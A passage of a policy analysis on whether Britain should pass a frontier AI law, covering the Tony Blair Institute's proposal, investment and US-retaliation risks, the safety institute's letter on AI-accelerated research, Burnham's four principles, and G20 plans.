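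In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, proposes a compromise in which a narrow frontier bill would leave details such as thresholds, model access and reporting formats to expert authorities. The think tank argues against making the safety institute a regulator because this would threaten the safety institute's status as "a trusted, independent technical body".

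Separating the tester from the regulator would probably help, but only partly. Developers would expect bad results to reach the regulator, and a regulator that never saw them would not be much use. The risk that companies would cooperate less is also easy to exaggerate. They already know that the institute is part of the government and advises ministers, and they have continued to cooperate even though it keeps finding flaws in their models.

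The case for a law is harder to make for September's interruption. If Britain had required every developer to submit its models to the institute before releasing them to British users, Anthropic would have had to defy the White House's request to wait, break British law or release its model later in Britain. It would almost certainly have chosen the delay. A British threat to keep Anthropic's models out would not have been very convincing, because Britain had asked Washington only three months earlier to exempt it from a ban on them.

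British law would have more influence over work done in the developers' London offices, but a duty limited to models developed in Britain would give companies a reason to do that work elsewhere. A government that wants both the research offices and the safety rules should apply the duty to every model sold in Britain, even though this would not cover models that companies use only internally in California.

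Parliament could address some of the ten gaps without asking developers for unreleased models. It could protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents that affect Britain. These measures would cost little for developers that already have to report incidents in California.

### The case that a law would cost investment

The strongest reason to expect Britain to lose from a frontier AI law is that research offices can move. A company can stop hiring in London far more easily than it can abandon a data centre, and it might see even a mild law as the start of something stricter. If the law sent ten researchers' jobs to another city, the loss would go unnoticed in Britain.

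It is less clear where those jobs would go. The EU and California already regulate frontier developers, and Australia plans to, so a light British law would be no stricter than the rules in most places that compete with London for researchers.

The law could hurt British start-ups if it applied to them as they grew, the objection Mistral's co-founder made in France. A high threshold would exempt most of them, though a successful start-up would eventually reach it.

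The American government may be a bigger worry than the companies, because Trump has threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules. Retaliation could hurt British exporters that have nothing to do with AI. That would be a real diplomatic drawback of legislating, but it would not prove that investors dislike safety rules.

Delay has also left companies uncertain. They have known since 2024 that Britain might regulate frontier models, but not when, how strictly or whether the law would cover copyright, and they have not had the clear rules that were supposed to make regulation attractive.

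### The institute's letter and Burnham's four principles

On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter about the pace of AI development. The next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up the work. They did not know whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. They believed that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

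Company evidence supported the directors' concern. In his December letter to White, Byrne noted that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's findings about the acceleration of Anthropic's research and had called them serious. Burnham added that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

He then set out four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. And AI should be a force for good and be kept from those who would misuse it. Byrne welcomed the principles, which overlap with his committee's proposals on incident reports and independent checks.

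According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham "asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Companies do not have to comply with this request, and he did not announce a frontier bill. His principle of control requires somebody to step in when a system goes wrong, but he did not say who would do this or what legal power they would have.

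The government did promise a cyber security law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets tougher rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. A hospital attacked by an AI agent might have to report it within a day, but the Prime Minister's Office's description of the bill mentions no such requirement for the agent's developer.

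Burnham's government also provided another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how much would go to testing, so the sum can't be compared directly with the institute's annual budget.

Burnham's larger plans are international. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He has offered other countries the expertise of the institute, which will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The business committee wants to go further and is gathering evidence on a global convention.

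Narayan is right that one country can't control models that anyone can download, which is a good reason to seek an international agreement. But the G20 works by consensus, and Ahmed reports that the White House has warned members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Trump fears that slowing American laboratories would help China. Any agreement that America and China both accept may require little of developers, and Britain could wait another year for it without passing the law Labour promised in 2024.
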